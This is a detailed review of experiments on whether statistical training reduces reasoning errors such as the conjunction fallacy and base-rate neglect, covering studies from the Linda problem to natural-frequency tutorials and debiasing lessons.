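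The results were mixed, so Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people recruited online in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They registered their plans in advance and showed each person only one of the phrases. The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

| Phrase | 2001, first experiment | 2001, second experiment | 2001, third experiment | 2021 |
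|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

The second experiment of 2001 supported Hertwig, because "and are" lowered the estimate for feminist bank tellers almost to the level for bank tellers alone. The much larger 2021 study supported Kahneman, because estimates for feminist bank tellers were about twice as high as for bank tellers with either phrase. Neither questionnaire included extra statements.

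But the same 1,032 people did not make the error about James, a former troublemaker from a bohemian family who had travelled to Asia to learn crafts. They estimated that 18 of 100 people like him were Republicans and that about 15 were both Republicans and artists. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the sketch of James pointed less strongly to the added detail. Participants thought that 36 of 100 people like him were artists, whereas 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists. The conjunction fallacy therefore depends on a sketch that strongly favours the added detail, and is not just a misunderstanding of "and".

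This replication did not compare people by statistical training, but it weakens the idea that trained people do better only because they know the vocabulary, since people still make the error when the vocabulary changes. If the main benefit of training were a better understanding of "probable", the doctoral students should also have done much better than the undergraduates on the 1983 list test, but they did not.

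### Money and discussion

People in the early studies worked alone and had little reason to think hard. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two statements about Linda to 361 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some were paid $2 whatever they answered, and others were paid $4 only if they were right. Some worked alone, and others talked in groups of two or three before answering individually.

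| | Errors with a flat $2 | Errors with $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

Charness and colleagues concluded that the conjunction fallacy matters little for economics, because people usually take advice on important decisions and have something to lose.

The effect of the money is unclear because the students who could earn $4 were also told that there was a correct answer, and the others were not. Being told this may have helped more than the money, because it showed students that they were not being asked for an opinion. The prize alone did not help in the die problem, where students won money if their chosen sequence appeared. There, 65% made the wrong choice when the bet was real and 62% did so when it was imaginary. However, the two problems are too different for a firm conclusion.

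Discussion reduced errors, but less than it would have if one person who saw the answer could always convince the others. In that case, a group would err only when every member would have erred alone. With a flat $2 payment, individuals erred 58% of the time, so the error rate would have been .58², or 34%, in pairs and .58³, or 20%, in threes. The actual rates were 48% and 26%. A trained person can presumably help a group avoid the error, but may not persuade everyone.

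The 58% error rate that Charness and colleagues found among students who worked alone for a flat fee complicates the training question most. Tversky and Kahneman had found 85% with the same two statements. When Charness and colleagues left the word "single" out of the sketch, the rate fell further, to 36%. They did not report how much statistics their students had studied, so courses may account for part of the difference between 58% and 85%. But if two groups of students can differ by 27 points on the same question, differences other than training could also explain part of the 46-point gap between the undergraduates and the graduate students in 1983.

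### Base-rate neglect

Training may help less with base rates because the errors are harder to notice. Someone who rates "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller" has broken a rule that they can check by comparing the two descriptions. But when a volunteer says there is a 50% chance that Jack is an engineer, the mistake shows up only in a calculation or in a comparison with another group. In this respect, the engineer and lawyer problem resembles the versions of the Linda problem in which training made no difference.

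*On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972), an early version of the base-rate research, reported that both "naïve and sophisticated subjects" predict by resemblance. The clearest example is the psychology graduate students who judged Tom W. They knew that computer science was a small field and still ranked it above much larger ones. But untrained people did not judge Tom W., and the engineer and lawyer study did not separate its volunteers by training. These studies show that people with statistical training can neglect base rates, but not whether they do so less than other people.

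Later research has linked numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, with less base-rate neglect. But numeracy differs from statistical training, so the link does not show that courses help.

Chan and Feldman (2024), in *Representativeness heuristic in intuitive predictions*, plan to repeat all seven studies from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 article, including those about Tom W. and about engineers and lawyers. They aim to recruit 800 people online. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, accepted the plan for Peer Community in Registered Reports in May 2024, before data collection. The results may add to the evidence, but they do not seem to have appeared yet.

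Naseem Dillman-Hasso, who reviewed the plan, said that earlier attempts to repeat the 1973 studies had given inconsistent results, possibly because some made it clearer than others that the sketches were chosen at random. Dillman-Hasso also objected to each person doing all seven studies, since practice on the early ones might improve answers to the later ones. Another reviewer, Peter White, suggested checking whether the results also held for the first study each person saw. Online participants may have had plenty of practice already. In one of Dillman-Hasso's own samples, from the same recruitment site, the median participant had completed 1,719 studies.

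Chan and Feldman will measure people's statistical knowledge in their replication, but their *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609* links this measure to regression to the mean. The replication will not show whether statistical knowledge reduces base-rate neglect unless they also relate it to people's answers about Jack and Tom W.

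## Does learning statistics change how people reason about everyday events?

Tversky and Kahneman designed the Linda problem to produce an error, so it is a hard test of statistical training. Nisbett and colleagues studied easier questions, such as why a baseball player who has a brilliant first season usually does worse in the second, or whether to choose a college based on one visit. People who had learned some statistics reasoned better about such questions than people who had not, and some of the evidence comes from randomized experiments.

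### Rough rules that people already have

Nisbett and colleagues claimed that people already have rough, intuitive versions of statistical rules, which they called statistical heuristics. For example, people sense that an employer learns more from a 20-minute job interview than from a 5-minute one. They also claimed that these rules are abstract, meaning that people use the same rule to reason about interviews and slot machines. If so, teaching someone to use a rule better should improve their reasoning about every subject to which it applies.

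Most psychologists of the time expected that learning statistics would not change how people reason about everyday events. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), trace this view to Edward Thorndike, who found in the early 1900s that practising one task helped little with another. For example, people who had practised estimating the areas of rectangles still had trouble with rectangles of a different size and shape.

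People often fail to use the statistical rules they have. Nisbett and colleagues named three conditions that make people more likely to use them: chance plays a visible role, the culture expects statistical explanations, and the sampling process is clear. The sampling process is clear with a die, because anyone can see that it has six faces and could be thrown again. It is much harder to say what it would mean to repeat a first meeting with a stranger.

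Sport usually meets the other two conditions better than social life does. People can see chance at work when a football bounces oddly, but they can't see which topics came up by accident in a job interview. Sports fans also often say that any team can beat any other on a given day, while people rarely say that how kind or charming someone seems on a given day is partly luck.

In one experiment, Nisbett and colleagues varied only how visible chance was. They told 157 students about David, who is choosing between two colleges. His friends at the first college like it and his friends at the second have many complaints, but David spends a day at each and prefers the second. When asked what David should do and why, 35% of the students mentioned a statistical consideration, such as how little he could learn in a day. In another version, David chose what to see on his visits by dropping a pencil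 onto a list of classes and activities, and 56% mentioned one. Choosing at random made David's evidence slightly better, because he saw a random sample of each college. Yet it made students trust his impressions less, apparently by reminding them that the impressions were only a sample.

Experience with a subject may help in the same way. The same students read about a coach whose most brilliant players at try-outs usually turn out to be only somewhat better than the rest. Of the students who had played team sports, 56% chose the explanation that those players had performed unusually well for them at the try-outs, compared with 35% of the others. When the story was about actors at an audition, the figures were 59% for students with acting experience and 29% for those without. Only 17 of the students who read the acting version had acted, and people who take up acting may differ from others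 in more than their experience. But few of these students had studied statistics, so the result suggests that experience with a subject can sometimes encourage statistical reasoning without statistical training.

### A 25-minute lesson

In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) tested whether teaching the law of large numbers improves everyday reasoning. Their first experiment involved 347 adults and high-school students from the New Jersey suburbs, who took part in small groups. Each group was randomly assigned a lesson.

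Some groups learned the law of large numbers in the abstract. They read four pages about samples and populations, then watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from a glass urn containing 70% blue and 30% red. The experimenter wrote on a blackboard how far each sample was from the true mix. Other groups instead read three everyday problems with model answers. A third set had both lessons, which took about 25 minutes. A fourth read only a one-sentence definition of the law and a brief example, and a fifth had no lesson.

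Everyone then wrote answers to the same problems, 15 of which involved the law of large numbers. Of those 15, five involved obvious chance, such as a lottery or a slot machine, five concerned measurable things, such as athletic or academic results, and five concerned personal impressions, such as whether a new nurse is compassionate.

In the slot machine problem, a traveller called Keith meets an old man in a Nevada gas station who has played its two machines for years. The man says that the left machine gives about an even chance of winning and that the right one is much worse. Keith plays each for a couple of minutes. He loses almost twice as often as he wins on the left machine and wins more often than he loses on the right. He decides that the old man is wrong about which machine is better.

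Fong and colleagues sorted the answers into three grades:

- A non-statistical answer ignored chance and sample size. One person wrote that Keith's reasoning was poor if the old man's information was accurate, but that the man might have been deceiving him.
- A poor statistical answer mentioned chance but misused it. One person thought that each man had simply had better luck on a different machine, and that neither machine was really better.
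- A good statistical answer applied the law correctly. One person pointed out that Keith was relying on a handful of trials, while the old man had years of them, so Keith's margin of error was much greater.

An example with invented numbers shows why the last answer is right. Suppose Keith played the left machine 20 times and lost 13. If his chance of winning each play were even, he would still lose 13 or more about 13% of the time. The standard error of his share of wins is about 11 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the old man if he had played 2,000 times.

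The table shows how the lessons changed people's answers. The last column multiplies the first two.

| Lesson | Statistical answers | Share of these that were good | Good statistical answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence reminder | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule only | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Examples only | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The full lesson doubled the share of good answers. The reminder made almost no difference, so the trained groups were probably not just writing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Even after the full lesson, more than a third of the answers made no use of statistics.

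Across all the groups, people gave statistical answers to 75% of the problems with obvious chance, 48% of those about measurable things and 33% of those about personal impressions. But when people did use statistics, the quality of their answers did not differ significantly between the three types. The main difficulty with problems about personal impressions, such as the one about a compassionate nurse, is therefore recognising that statistics apply rather than knowing how to use them. The lessons helped about as much with these problems as with those about obvious chance, such as slot machines.

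The grades measure the type of reasoning in an answer, which is not quite the same as how sensible the answer is. For example, the person who suspected the old man of lying had a reasonable worry but got the lowest grade. Just before the test, the trained groups also read that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. The reminder group's results show that a hint is not enough by itself, but the hint may have helped people who had just had a lesson. This experiment therefore does not show that they would have used the law unprompted.

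### Does the subject of the examples matter?

The examples in the first experiment were all about measurable things, yet people who studied them improved just as much on the other problems. Fong and colleagues examined this more closely in a second experiment with 166 University of Michigan undergraduates. Three groups learned the rule and then each read examples of only one type, while a fourth group had no lesson.

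| Examples in the lesson | Statistical answers | Share of these that were good |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 53% | 47% |
| Obvious chance | 72% | 70% |
| Measurable things | 81% | 70% |
| Personal impressions | 79% | 66% |

No group consistently did best on the kind of problem it had studied, which suggests that the students learned more than how to handle that one kind. Students who had studied examples in which chance played an obvious role were slightly less likely than the other trained students to reason statistically about new problems of that kind.

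This supports the claim that the rule is abstract, but Fong and colleagues warned that training may not always transfer so well. Their three types were very broad, and a lesson on a narrower subject, such as sport, might have helped mainly with that subject. The students also took the test straight after the lesson, with the rule fresh in their minds. The subject of the examples could matter more after a delay.

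A little training could also do harm if it led people to dismiss every sample as too small. Fong and colleagues checked for this with seven problems in which the sample was large enough. In the first experiment, hardly anyone made this mistake on three problems, and about 10% did on a fourth, with or without a lesson. On the other three, about 16% of people who had had a lesson made it, compared with 10% of those who hadn't. Mistakes were more common in the second experiment, among trained and untrained people alike. The lessons therefore caused a few mistakes of this kind, but far fewer than the number of good answers they added.

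The opposite danger is trusting a large sample too much. In one example from the lesson, a student found that 68% of 110 baseball players had improved after getting married, and concluded that marriage helps a player's performance. The model answer was that the student was right, because 110 is a large sample. But the size of the sample shows only that the improvement was probably not a fluke. Young players may improve as they gain experience, married or not, and the student had not compared the married players with unmarried players of the same age.

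Three of the test problems involved large but biased samples. In one, a brewery tests 300 cases of new bottles just after mechanics have tuned the filling machine unusually well. Fong and colleagues counted how many people wrongly criticised the size of these samples, but did not report whether the lessons affected how often people noticed the bias.

### Disappointing restaurants

A third experiment compared people with different amounts of statistical training. They read about a businesswoman who is usually disappointed when she returns to a restaurant after an excellent first meal, and explained why this happens.

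The answer is regression to the mean. Far more restaurants serve an excellent meal now and then than serve one every time, so a single excellent meal probably came from a good restaurant on a lucky day. Many people suggested other causes, such as the chef quitting or the woman's expectations rising. Nisbett later wrote in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* that such explanations "are not necessarily wrong" but miss the statistical point.

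Only about 5% of the college students who had never studied statistics gave a statistical answer. The share rose with each level of training, reaching 80% among the staff of a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had doctorates and had taken many statistics courses. About 10% of the untrained students' statistical answers were good, compared with almost 80% of the laboratory staff's.

Another version made the role of chance obvious by having a businessman in Japan, who cannot read the menu, drop a pencil on it and order whatever is nearest. This helped untrained students notice that chance was involved, and half of them now gave a statistical answer. It did not improve how they reasoned about chance, as their answers were no better in quality.

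The difference between 5% and 80% is too large to be due to chance, even though only about 20 untrained students saw the version without the pencil. But it does not measure the effect of statistics courses. Fong and colleagues acknowledged that the scientists probably had more general ability, and that scientific work teaches people about chance in other ways. The setting may also have mattered, since the scientists answered the question at a talk on probabilistic reasoning and the untrained students answered it at a lecture on attitudes. A middle group of psychology graduate students answered it at the first meeting of a statistical methods course.

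### A telephone survey about sport

The fourth experiment avoided most of these problems. Fong and colleagues randomly chose 193 men from an introductory statistics course at Michigan and called about half of them in the first week of term and the rest in the last week. The caller said she was surveying students' opinions on sport and began with ordinary questions about current controversies. None of the students said they suspected the survey was connected to their course.

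One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year, the best new player of the season, usually does worse in his second year. A typical non-statistical answer was that he stops trying so hard. A good statistical answer was that every player's results vary, and the winner has probably had an exceptional year.

Another question was why the best batting average after two weeks of the season is usually about .450, even though nobody has ever kept up such an average for a whole season. A batting average is the share of a player's official attempts, called at-bats, that produce a hit. A player whose long-run average is .300 has about a 3% chance of getting at least 18 hits in 40 at-bats, which is an average of .450 or better. In a league with many good players, someone is likely to do this, but it is practically impossible for a .300 hitter to average .450 over 500 at-bats.

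| Question | Statistical answers, first week | Statistical answers, last week | Good statistical answers overall, first week | Good statistical answers overall, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rookie of the Year | 16% | 37% | 2% | 14% |
| Early batting averages | 50% | 70% | 12% | 35% |

The course made no difference on two other questions. One asked students to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. The other asked whether the better of two squash players should prefer a tie-break of one point or of five. The longer tie-break favours the stronger player because luck matters less when more points are played. A player who wins 60% of points has a 60% chance of winning a single point but a 68% chance of winning the best of five. This reasoning directly applies the law of large numbers, and Fong and colleagues could not explain why the course had not helped.

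The reports of the survey also differ. In 1983, Nisbett and colleagues wrote that the course improved answers to three of five questions, but the 1986 article describes gains on two of four. In both accounts, two questions showed no improvement.

Of the four experiments, this one gives the best evidence that people use statistics unprompted after a course. The students did not know they were being tested, and they were called at random times, so the two groups should have been similar in ability. But the experiment did not include students who were not taking statistics, so other courses may have contributed. Some weaker students may also have dropped out before the last week. Sport was also a favourable subject. Nisbett and colleagues had cited it as a subject in which people expect statistical explanations, and Fong and colleagues left out students who said they knew little about it.

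### Two years of graduate school

Lehman and colleagues studied graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at Michigan. They expected psychology and medicine to improve statistical reasoning because both fields deal with uncertain effects that have many causes. Chemistry students mostly learn about causes that always produce the same effect, and law students study rules and obligations.

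The students took a 40- to 60-minute test. Some questions involved the law of large numbers or regression to the mean, including a multiple-choice version of the batting-average question. Others tested whether students could spot a misleading comparison. In one, a mayor credited his police chief with a 12% fall in crime, and students had to see that an 18% fall in the nearest similar cities would undermine this claim. The test also covered verbal reasoning and conditional logic (reasoning about "if ... then" statements).

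Lehman and colleagues first compared 396 first-year students with 157 students who were mostly in their third year. A field could seem to improve reasoning in this comparison just because weaker students had left. This was a real risk in chemistry, where nearly half of the students dropped out and those who left had much lower admission scores.

Lehman and colleagues therefore retested 206 of the first-year students two years later. Comparing students with their own earlier scores rules out the possibility that the later group was simply more able. The second test used different questions. They also gave the test twice, six weeks apart, to 129 other medical students and found no improvement, so practice is an unlikely explanation.

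Psychology students improved greatly on the statistical and comparison questions, and medical students improved moderately. Law and chemistry students showed no significant gain. Based on the published test results, dividing each field's average gain by the standard deviation of individual gains gives about 1.1 for psychology, 0.33 for medicine and 0.13 for law. The figure for chemistry was below 0.24, but only 18 chemistry students remained, so the study could easily have missed a gain as large as the one in medicine. Nisbett's later statement that chemistry and law do "nothing whatever" for this kind of reasoning is therefore too strong.

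The students had chosen their own fields, so those in psychology might have improved anyway. Two results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The students who took the test twice had started with similar scores on the statistical and comparison questions in all four fields. Verbal reasoning also improved only slightly in every field, so the psychology students were not just developing faster in general.

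Lehman and colleagues combined the statistical and comparison questions into one score because students who did well on one type tended to do well on the other. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning about control groups rather than sample size. The questions were also multiple-choice, so a student who would never have thought of luck could still recognise "a lucky fluke" as the best of five explanations for a high batting average.

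The researchers then compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The difference was smaller among psychology students there than at Michigan, so the researchers separated students in social-science branches, such as social and clinical psychology, from those in natural-science branches, such as physiological psychology. The table gives average scores on the statistical and comparison questions, adjusted for differences in admission scores.

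| Field | First-year students | Third-year students |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social-science branches | 40.5% (17 students) | 64.2% (15 students) |
| Psychology, natural-science branches | 47.4% (8 students) | 36.1% (9 students) |
| Chemistry | 29.0% (31 students) | 33.8% (25 students) |

Lehman and colleagues suggested that social-science students learn more because they apply statistics to everyday behaviour in their research. This is plausible, but they separated the social-science and natural-science psychology students only after finding a smaller effect than they expected. The natural-science groups had only eight and nine people, and the researchers themselves warned about these small numbers. When all the psychology students are combined, the average rises from roughly 43% to 54%, a much smaller improvement than 24 points.

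In a similar study of Michigan undergraduates, *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Undergraduate Education on Reasoning* (1990), Lehman and Nisbett tested the same students in their first and fourth years. Social-science students gained more in statistical reasoning and in judging comparisons than students of natural science and the humanities. Everyone was about three years older by the second test, so growing up could account for some of the improvement in every field. It is less likely to explain the differences between fields, although these students had also chosen their subjects.

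Nisbett reports that a course in formal logic did not help undergraduates with everyday problems in conditional logic. He thinks statistics is easier to teach because people already have a rough sense of its rules, while some rules of formal logic have little connection with how people normally think. In *Teaching reasoning* (1987), Nisbett, Fong and colleagues concluded that psychologists had been too pessimistic about teaching general rules of reasoning.

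### Why do trained people still fail the classic problems?

Fong and colleagues cautioned that brief training, at least, might help only with problems that some untrained people already answer statistically. They deliberately left out problems that almost nobody answers that way, and cited several of Kahneman and Tversky's studies as examples. Slightly more than 20% of untrained people gave statistical answers even to Fong's problems about personal impressions.

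This limit makes sense if teaching sharpens a rule that people already have. To see Keith's mistake, people need only the idea that more plays give a better estimate. That idea is not enough for the hospital problem, as Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer argued. Nisbett and colleagues also noted that few people have much experience with samples of 15 or 45. The Linda problem meets none of their three conditions. It describes one person in detail, with no visible sample or sign of chance, and people do not normally discuss character in statistical terms.

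Longer training may help with harder problems. Most of the scientists gave a statistical explanation for the disappointing restaurants even without the pencil, although they differed from the students in much more than training. But the graduate students' answers about the flight instructors showed that long training does not always work either. That story has the same structure as the Rookie of the Year question, but the praise comes just before the worse performance, so it is easy to mistake for the cause.

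Some of the disagreement also comes from how researchers measured success, since the flight-school study had no untrained group for comparison. In the first week of their statistics course, 84% of students in the telephone survey explained the rookie's decline without mentioning chance. In the last week, 63% still did. The drop showed Fong and colleagues that the course had helped, but if they had called students only in the last week, they might have concluded that it had failed.

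## Which kinds of statistical training work, and how long do they last?

The 25-minute lesson on the law of large numbers worked well, but people took the test immediately afterwards. Later researchers tested people after weeks or months, or tried other kinds of lesson. People seem to remember how to turn probabilities into counts for longer than they remember a formula. But most of these studies used test problems very similar to those in the lesson, and in one experiment the benefit shrank by almost half when nobody told people to use what they had learned.

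### Two weeks later

Fong and Nisbett (1991), in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*, taught students the law of large numbers with examples from either sport or ability testing. Some students answered problems about both subjects straight after the lesson, and others did so two weeks later. Untrained students answered the same problems for comparison.

Right after the lesson, students did as well in the subject they had not studied as in the one they had. Two weeks later, they had kept the benefit in the subject they had studied and part of it in the other, where they still did better than untrained students.

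The immediate results, like those of the 1986 experiments, support the idea that people learn an abstract rule. The later results show that such a rule can be hard to recall without a reminder. A question about a batting average may remind students of a lesson about sport, while a question about an aptitude test may not. If so, the delay weakened students' ability to notice that the rule applied more than it weakened their knowledge of the rule.

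Reeves and Weisberg (1993), in *Abstract Versus Concrete Information as the Basis for Transfer in Problem Solving*, gave more weight to the examples. A student who has just read about a baseball player's lucky fortnight may solve a problem about a lucky test score by analogy. As the example fades from memory, only a very similar problem will bring it back. This account also fits both sets of results, so we cannot tell from them how much of the benefit came from the rule and how much from the examples. On either account, teaching with examples from several subjects should help.

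Kosonen and Winne (1995), in *Effects of Teaching Statistical Laws on Reasoning About Everyday Problems*, found that school students as well as undergraduates reasoned better about everyday problems after learning statistical rules. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on the abilities and schooling needed to get into a selective university.

### Formulas and counts

The law of large numbers is easy to state in words, but judging a probability from a base rate usually takes a calculation. Suppose 2% of people have a disease. A test detects 90% of those who have it, but also gives a positive result for 10% of those who don't. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

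With Bayes' rule, we divide the probability of being ill and testing positive by the total probability of testing positive:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.116 = 0.155

The chance that someone who tests positive is ill is about 16%. Many people answer close to 90% because they confuse this with the chance that someone who is ill tests positive.

The same problem is easier with natural frequencies, which are probabilities put as counts of cases. Imagine 1,000 people:

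- 20 have the disease, and 18 of them test positive.
- 980 do not have it, and 98 of them test positive.

So 116 people test positive, of whom 18 are ill. The answer is 18 out of 116, which is again about 16%.

The calculation is shorter because the counts already include the base rate. There are few true positives because few people were ill, so nobody has to remember to multiply by 2%. This works only if all the counts come from the same 1,000 people. "90 out of every 100 ill people" is also a count, but it leaves out how rare the illness is, so anyone using it still has to multiply by the base rate.

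Presenting information as counts helps even people who have had no training. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined two decades of experiments. About 4% of people solved Bayesian problems when the information was given as probabilities, compared with about 24% when it was given as natural frequencies (counts). About three-quarters therefore still failed with counts. Leaflets and newspapers often give percentages, so people also need to be able to convert these to counts themselves.

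Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught this skill in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001). Their computer tutorial taught some students to pick out the probabilities in a problem and put them into Bayes' formula (rule training). It taught others to turn the probabilities into natural frequencies (representation training). One way was to draw a tree, with the whole population at the top, the ill and the healthy below it, and the positive and negative tests below those. They tested the students before the tutorial, straight after it and some weeks later. In the second of their two studies, the last test came after about three months.

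Teaching students a formula and teaching them to draw up counts (representation training) both helped them solve problems with new stories, and neither method transferred better than the other. Representation training produced a larger improvement at first, and students kept most of it. Students who had learned the formula lost much of their gain within weeks.

This is probably because a formula is easy to get slightly wrong. A student who half remembers Bayes' rule may put the 10% where the 90% should go, and the result won't look odd. The tree is easier to rebuild from partial memory, because the student can ask how many people are ill and how many of those test positive.

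A larger and more recent trial had similar results. *How to Teach Bayesian Reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2025) compared four courses for medical and law students, and the courses that used natural frequencies produced the larger gains.

However, every problem in these studies states the base rate and the accuracy of the test. The students who judged Tom W. had to think of the sizes of the fields for themselves, and nobody told them how many computer scientists fit such a sketch. A tree shows people how to use a base rate once they have one, but tests that supply the base rate can't show whether a tree also prompts people to look for one.

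### Venn diagrams and a hint

Avoiding the conjunction fallacy requires no calculation, so a lesson can concentrate on the rule itself. A Venn diagram can illustrate the rule, with one circle for all bank tellers and another for all feminists. Feminist bank tellers are in the overlap, which lies wholly inside the bank-teller circle.

Franca Agnoli and David Krantz tested this kind of lesson in *Suppressing Natural Heuristics by Formal Instruction* (1989), using the Linda problem and similar problems. People who had just taken the lesson made the error on about 44% of the problems, compared with 73% for an untrained group.

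But Agnoli and Krantz had told people to apply the lesson. Truong objected in *Transfer Success on the Linda Problem* (2022) that nobody gives such instructions in ordinary life, and that two later studies with similar results had also made the connection to the lesson fairly obvious. The results showed that people could follow the rule when asked, but not that they would notice when it applied.

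Truong therefore ran a new experiment online with 453 people aged 18 to 25. Some studied a version of the 1989 lesson for about 20 minutes, while an untrained group read about the 1920s. Everyone then did several unrelated tasks, including a memory test, before reaching the Linda problem, which Truong had hidden among other reasoning questions. Truong told half of the trained people before the lesson that it would be relevant later and, just before the Linda problem, told them to use it. The other half got no hint.

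| Group | People | Errors on Linda |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 93 | 84% |
| Lesson without a hint | 184 | 62% |
| Lesson with a hint | 176 | 43% |

The lesson reduced errors by 22 percentage points without a hint and by 41 points with one. Presumably, many of the people who erred without a hint could have avoided the error with a reminder of the rule. The difference between the two trained groups may overstate how many, because the people given a hint knew during the lesson that it would matter and may have studied it more carefully. Even with the lesson and the hint, 43% made the error.

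The lesson probably worked because of what it taught. If it had simply made people more careful, the trained groups should also have improved on the other reasoning questions, but they did little better than the untrained group on most of them. Truong also gave everyone seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. People who solved more of them were more likely to answer the Linda problem correctly, but the benefit of the lesson was almost the same after adjusting for puzzle scores.

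The size of the benefit without a hint is less certain. Truong had decided in advance that an improvement of less than 15 points would be too small to matter in practice, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 13 to 31 points. The untrained group was also about a year younger on average than the others, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce in groups of this size. Truong recruited people from both a university and a commercial website and assigned them to groups in stages, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The age difference is unlikely to explain the 22-point improvement, but the comparison is weaker than it would have been with simple random assignment.

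The diagrams themselves may not have helped. Half of the trained people had a lesson with the same text but no diagrams. Without a hint, 59% of them made the error, compared with 65% of those who had seen diagrams. With a hint, the figures were 41% and 44%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The whole experiment took place in one sitting, which lasted well under an hour for most trained people. It therefore tests whether people notice that a fresh lesson applies, but not how long the lesson lasts.

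### Learning from simulated data

Tversky and Kahneman suggested in 1971 that students might learn how much samples vary by drawing many of them. *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?* (Bishop, Thompson and Parker, 2022) tested a version of this idea with 100 people who had studied life or social sciences at university for at least a term. In an online game built for the study, players acted as researchers and compared a treated group with a control group.

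Each round began with ten data points in each group, and the number doubled every two seconds, up to 320. The treatment had a real effect of 0.3 standard deviations in half the rounds and no effect in the rest. Players had to decide whether there was an effect, and could answer at any time or wait for more data. They gained four points for a correct answer and lost four for a mistake. They also earned a two-point bonus for answering correctly as soon as the evidence was strong, and the points were worth real money.

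Waiting helps because the observed difference between the groups becomes more reliable with more data. Suppose a player answers "real effect" whenever this difference is above 0.15, halfway between the two possibilities. The player's probability of being right depends on how much the observed difference varies by chance. Its standard error is about √(2/n) for n points in each group.

| Data points in each group | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a correct answer |
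|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 80 | 0.16 | 83% |
| 320 | 0.08 | 97% |

Players earned more in the last 20 rounds than in the first 20. Over a third said they had learned to wait for larger samples, and those players did better at the end. The study had no untrained group, but this matters little for the game, where practice almost certainly caused the improvement.

The players took a six-question quiz about sample size before and after the game, and their scores did not improve. The 98 people in the main analysis averaged 1.8 out of 6 before the game and 1.7 after it. Each question had four options, so guessing would give an average of 1.5. People who had improved most at the game gained no more on the quiz than the others.

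On two questions that resembled the hospital problem, the most common answer before the game was that sample size made no difference. It was still the most common answer after players had spent 80 rounds watching the averages of small samples fluctuate. Some players also made the opposite mistake of asking for more data than they needed. When a sample of 160 animals gave overwhelming evidence that the animals had been poisoned, the most common answer was to test 100 more.

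The study found no sign that the game helped players with the quiz, but it could have missed a small benefit. If a third of the players had each got one more quiz question right, the planned analysis would have had only about an even chance of detecting the improvement. Some players may also have lacked the background to learn much from the game, since about a third got fewer than three of six basic probability questions right.

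The players seem to have learned to wait for more points. To answer a question like the hospital problem, they would have had to understand why this worked and apply the same reasoning to births. Bishop and colleagues concluded that training with simulated data might need to include explicit instruction as well. The 1986 gumball lesson combined the two and improved reasoning, but Fong and colleagues left the hardest problems out of their test. It is therefore unclear whether adding an explanation to the game would be enough for the hospital problem.

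### Changing the first answer

A trained person might still have the wrong intuition and correct it after some thought. Training would then help less when people answer quickly or see no reason to reconsider.

Neilens (2005), in *Training and Dual Processes in Human Thinking*, found signs that lessons on the law of large numbers reduce bias when people explain their judgements, but not when they judge quickly. In two experiments with 30 people in each group, participants read arguments based on weak evidence, only some of which agreed with what they already believed. They explained each judgement in writing and also gave a quick rating of how strong the argument was. Untrained people tend to be less critical of weak evidence when they like its conclusion. After the lesson, this bias disappeared from the written explanations but remained in the quick ratings.

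The lesson may have changed how people reasoned when they had to give reasons, without changing their first impressions. The decision science students of 1983 showed a similar pattern. When they saw only one of the two statements about Linda, they ranked it much as untrained students did. But a quick rating may also partly measure agreement with the conclusion, since a person who agrees can call an argument persuasive while knowing that the evidence for it is poor.

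Esther Boissin, Serge Caparos, Wim De Neys and colleagues have tried to change people's first, intuitive answer. They began with an arithmetic puzzle in *From Bias to Sound Intuiting* (2021), then studied base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy in *Debiasing System 1* (2022). The training is a few practice problems with a short explanation of why the tempting answer is wrong and the other is right.

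The researchers ask people to answer each problem twice. People give the first answer against a deadline while also holding a pattern in memory, which leaves them little chance to work anything out. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like. If training only helps people correct themselves, it should improve the second answer but not the first.

In the 2022 study, training improved both people's first answers and their final ones, and most people gave the right answer from the outset. The improvement remained when the researchers retested them two months later. In *Adieu Bias* (2024), members of the same group reported that a French version of the training also worked.

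Two months is a long time for the effect of such a short lesson to last, but people may have learned only to choose the larger group. The base-rate problems typically involve two groups of very different sizes, such as 995 accountants and 5 boxers, and a person from one of them who is described as strong. That person is more likely to be a boxer only if strength is more than 199 times as common among boxers as among accountants. The larger group is therefore almost always the right answer, and someone who always chose it would score perfectly without having learned anything else.

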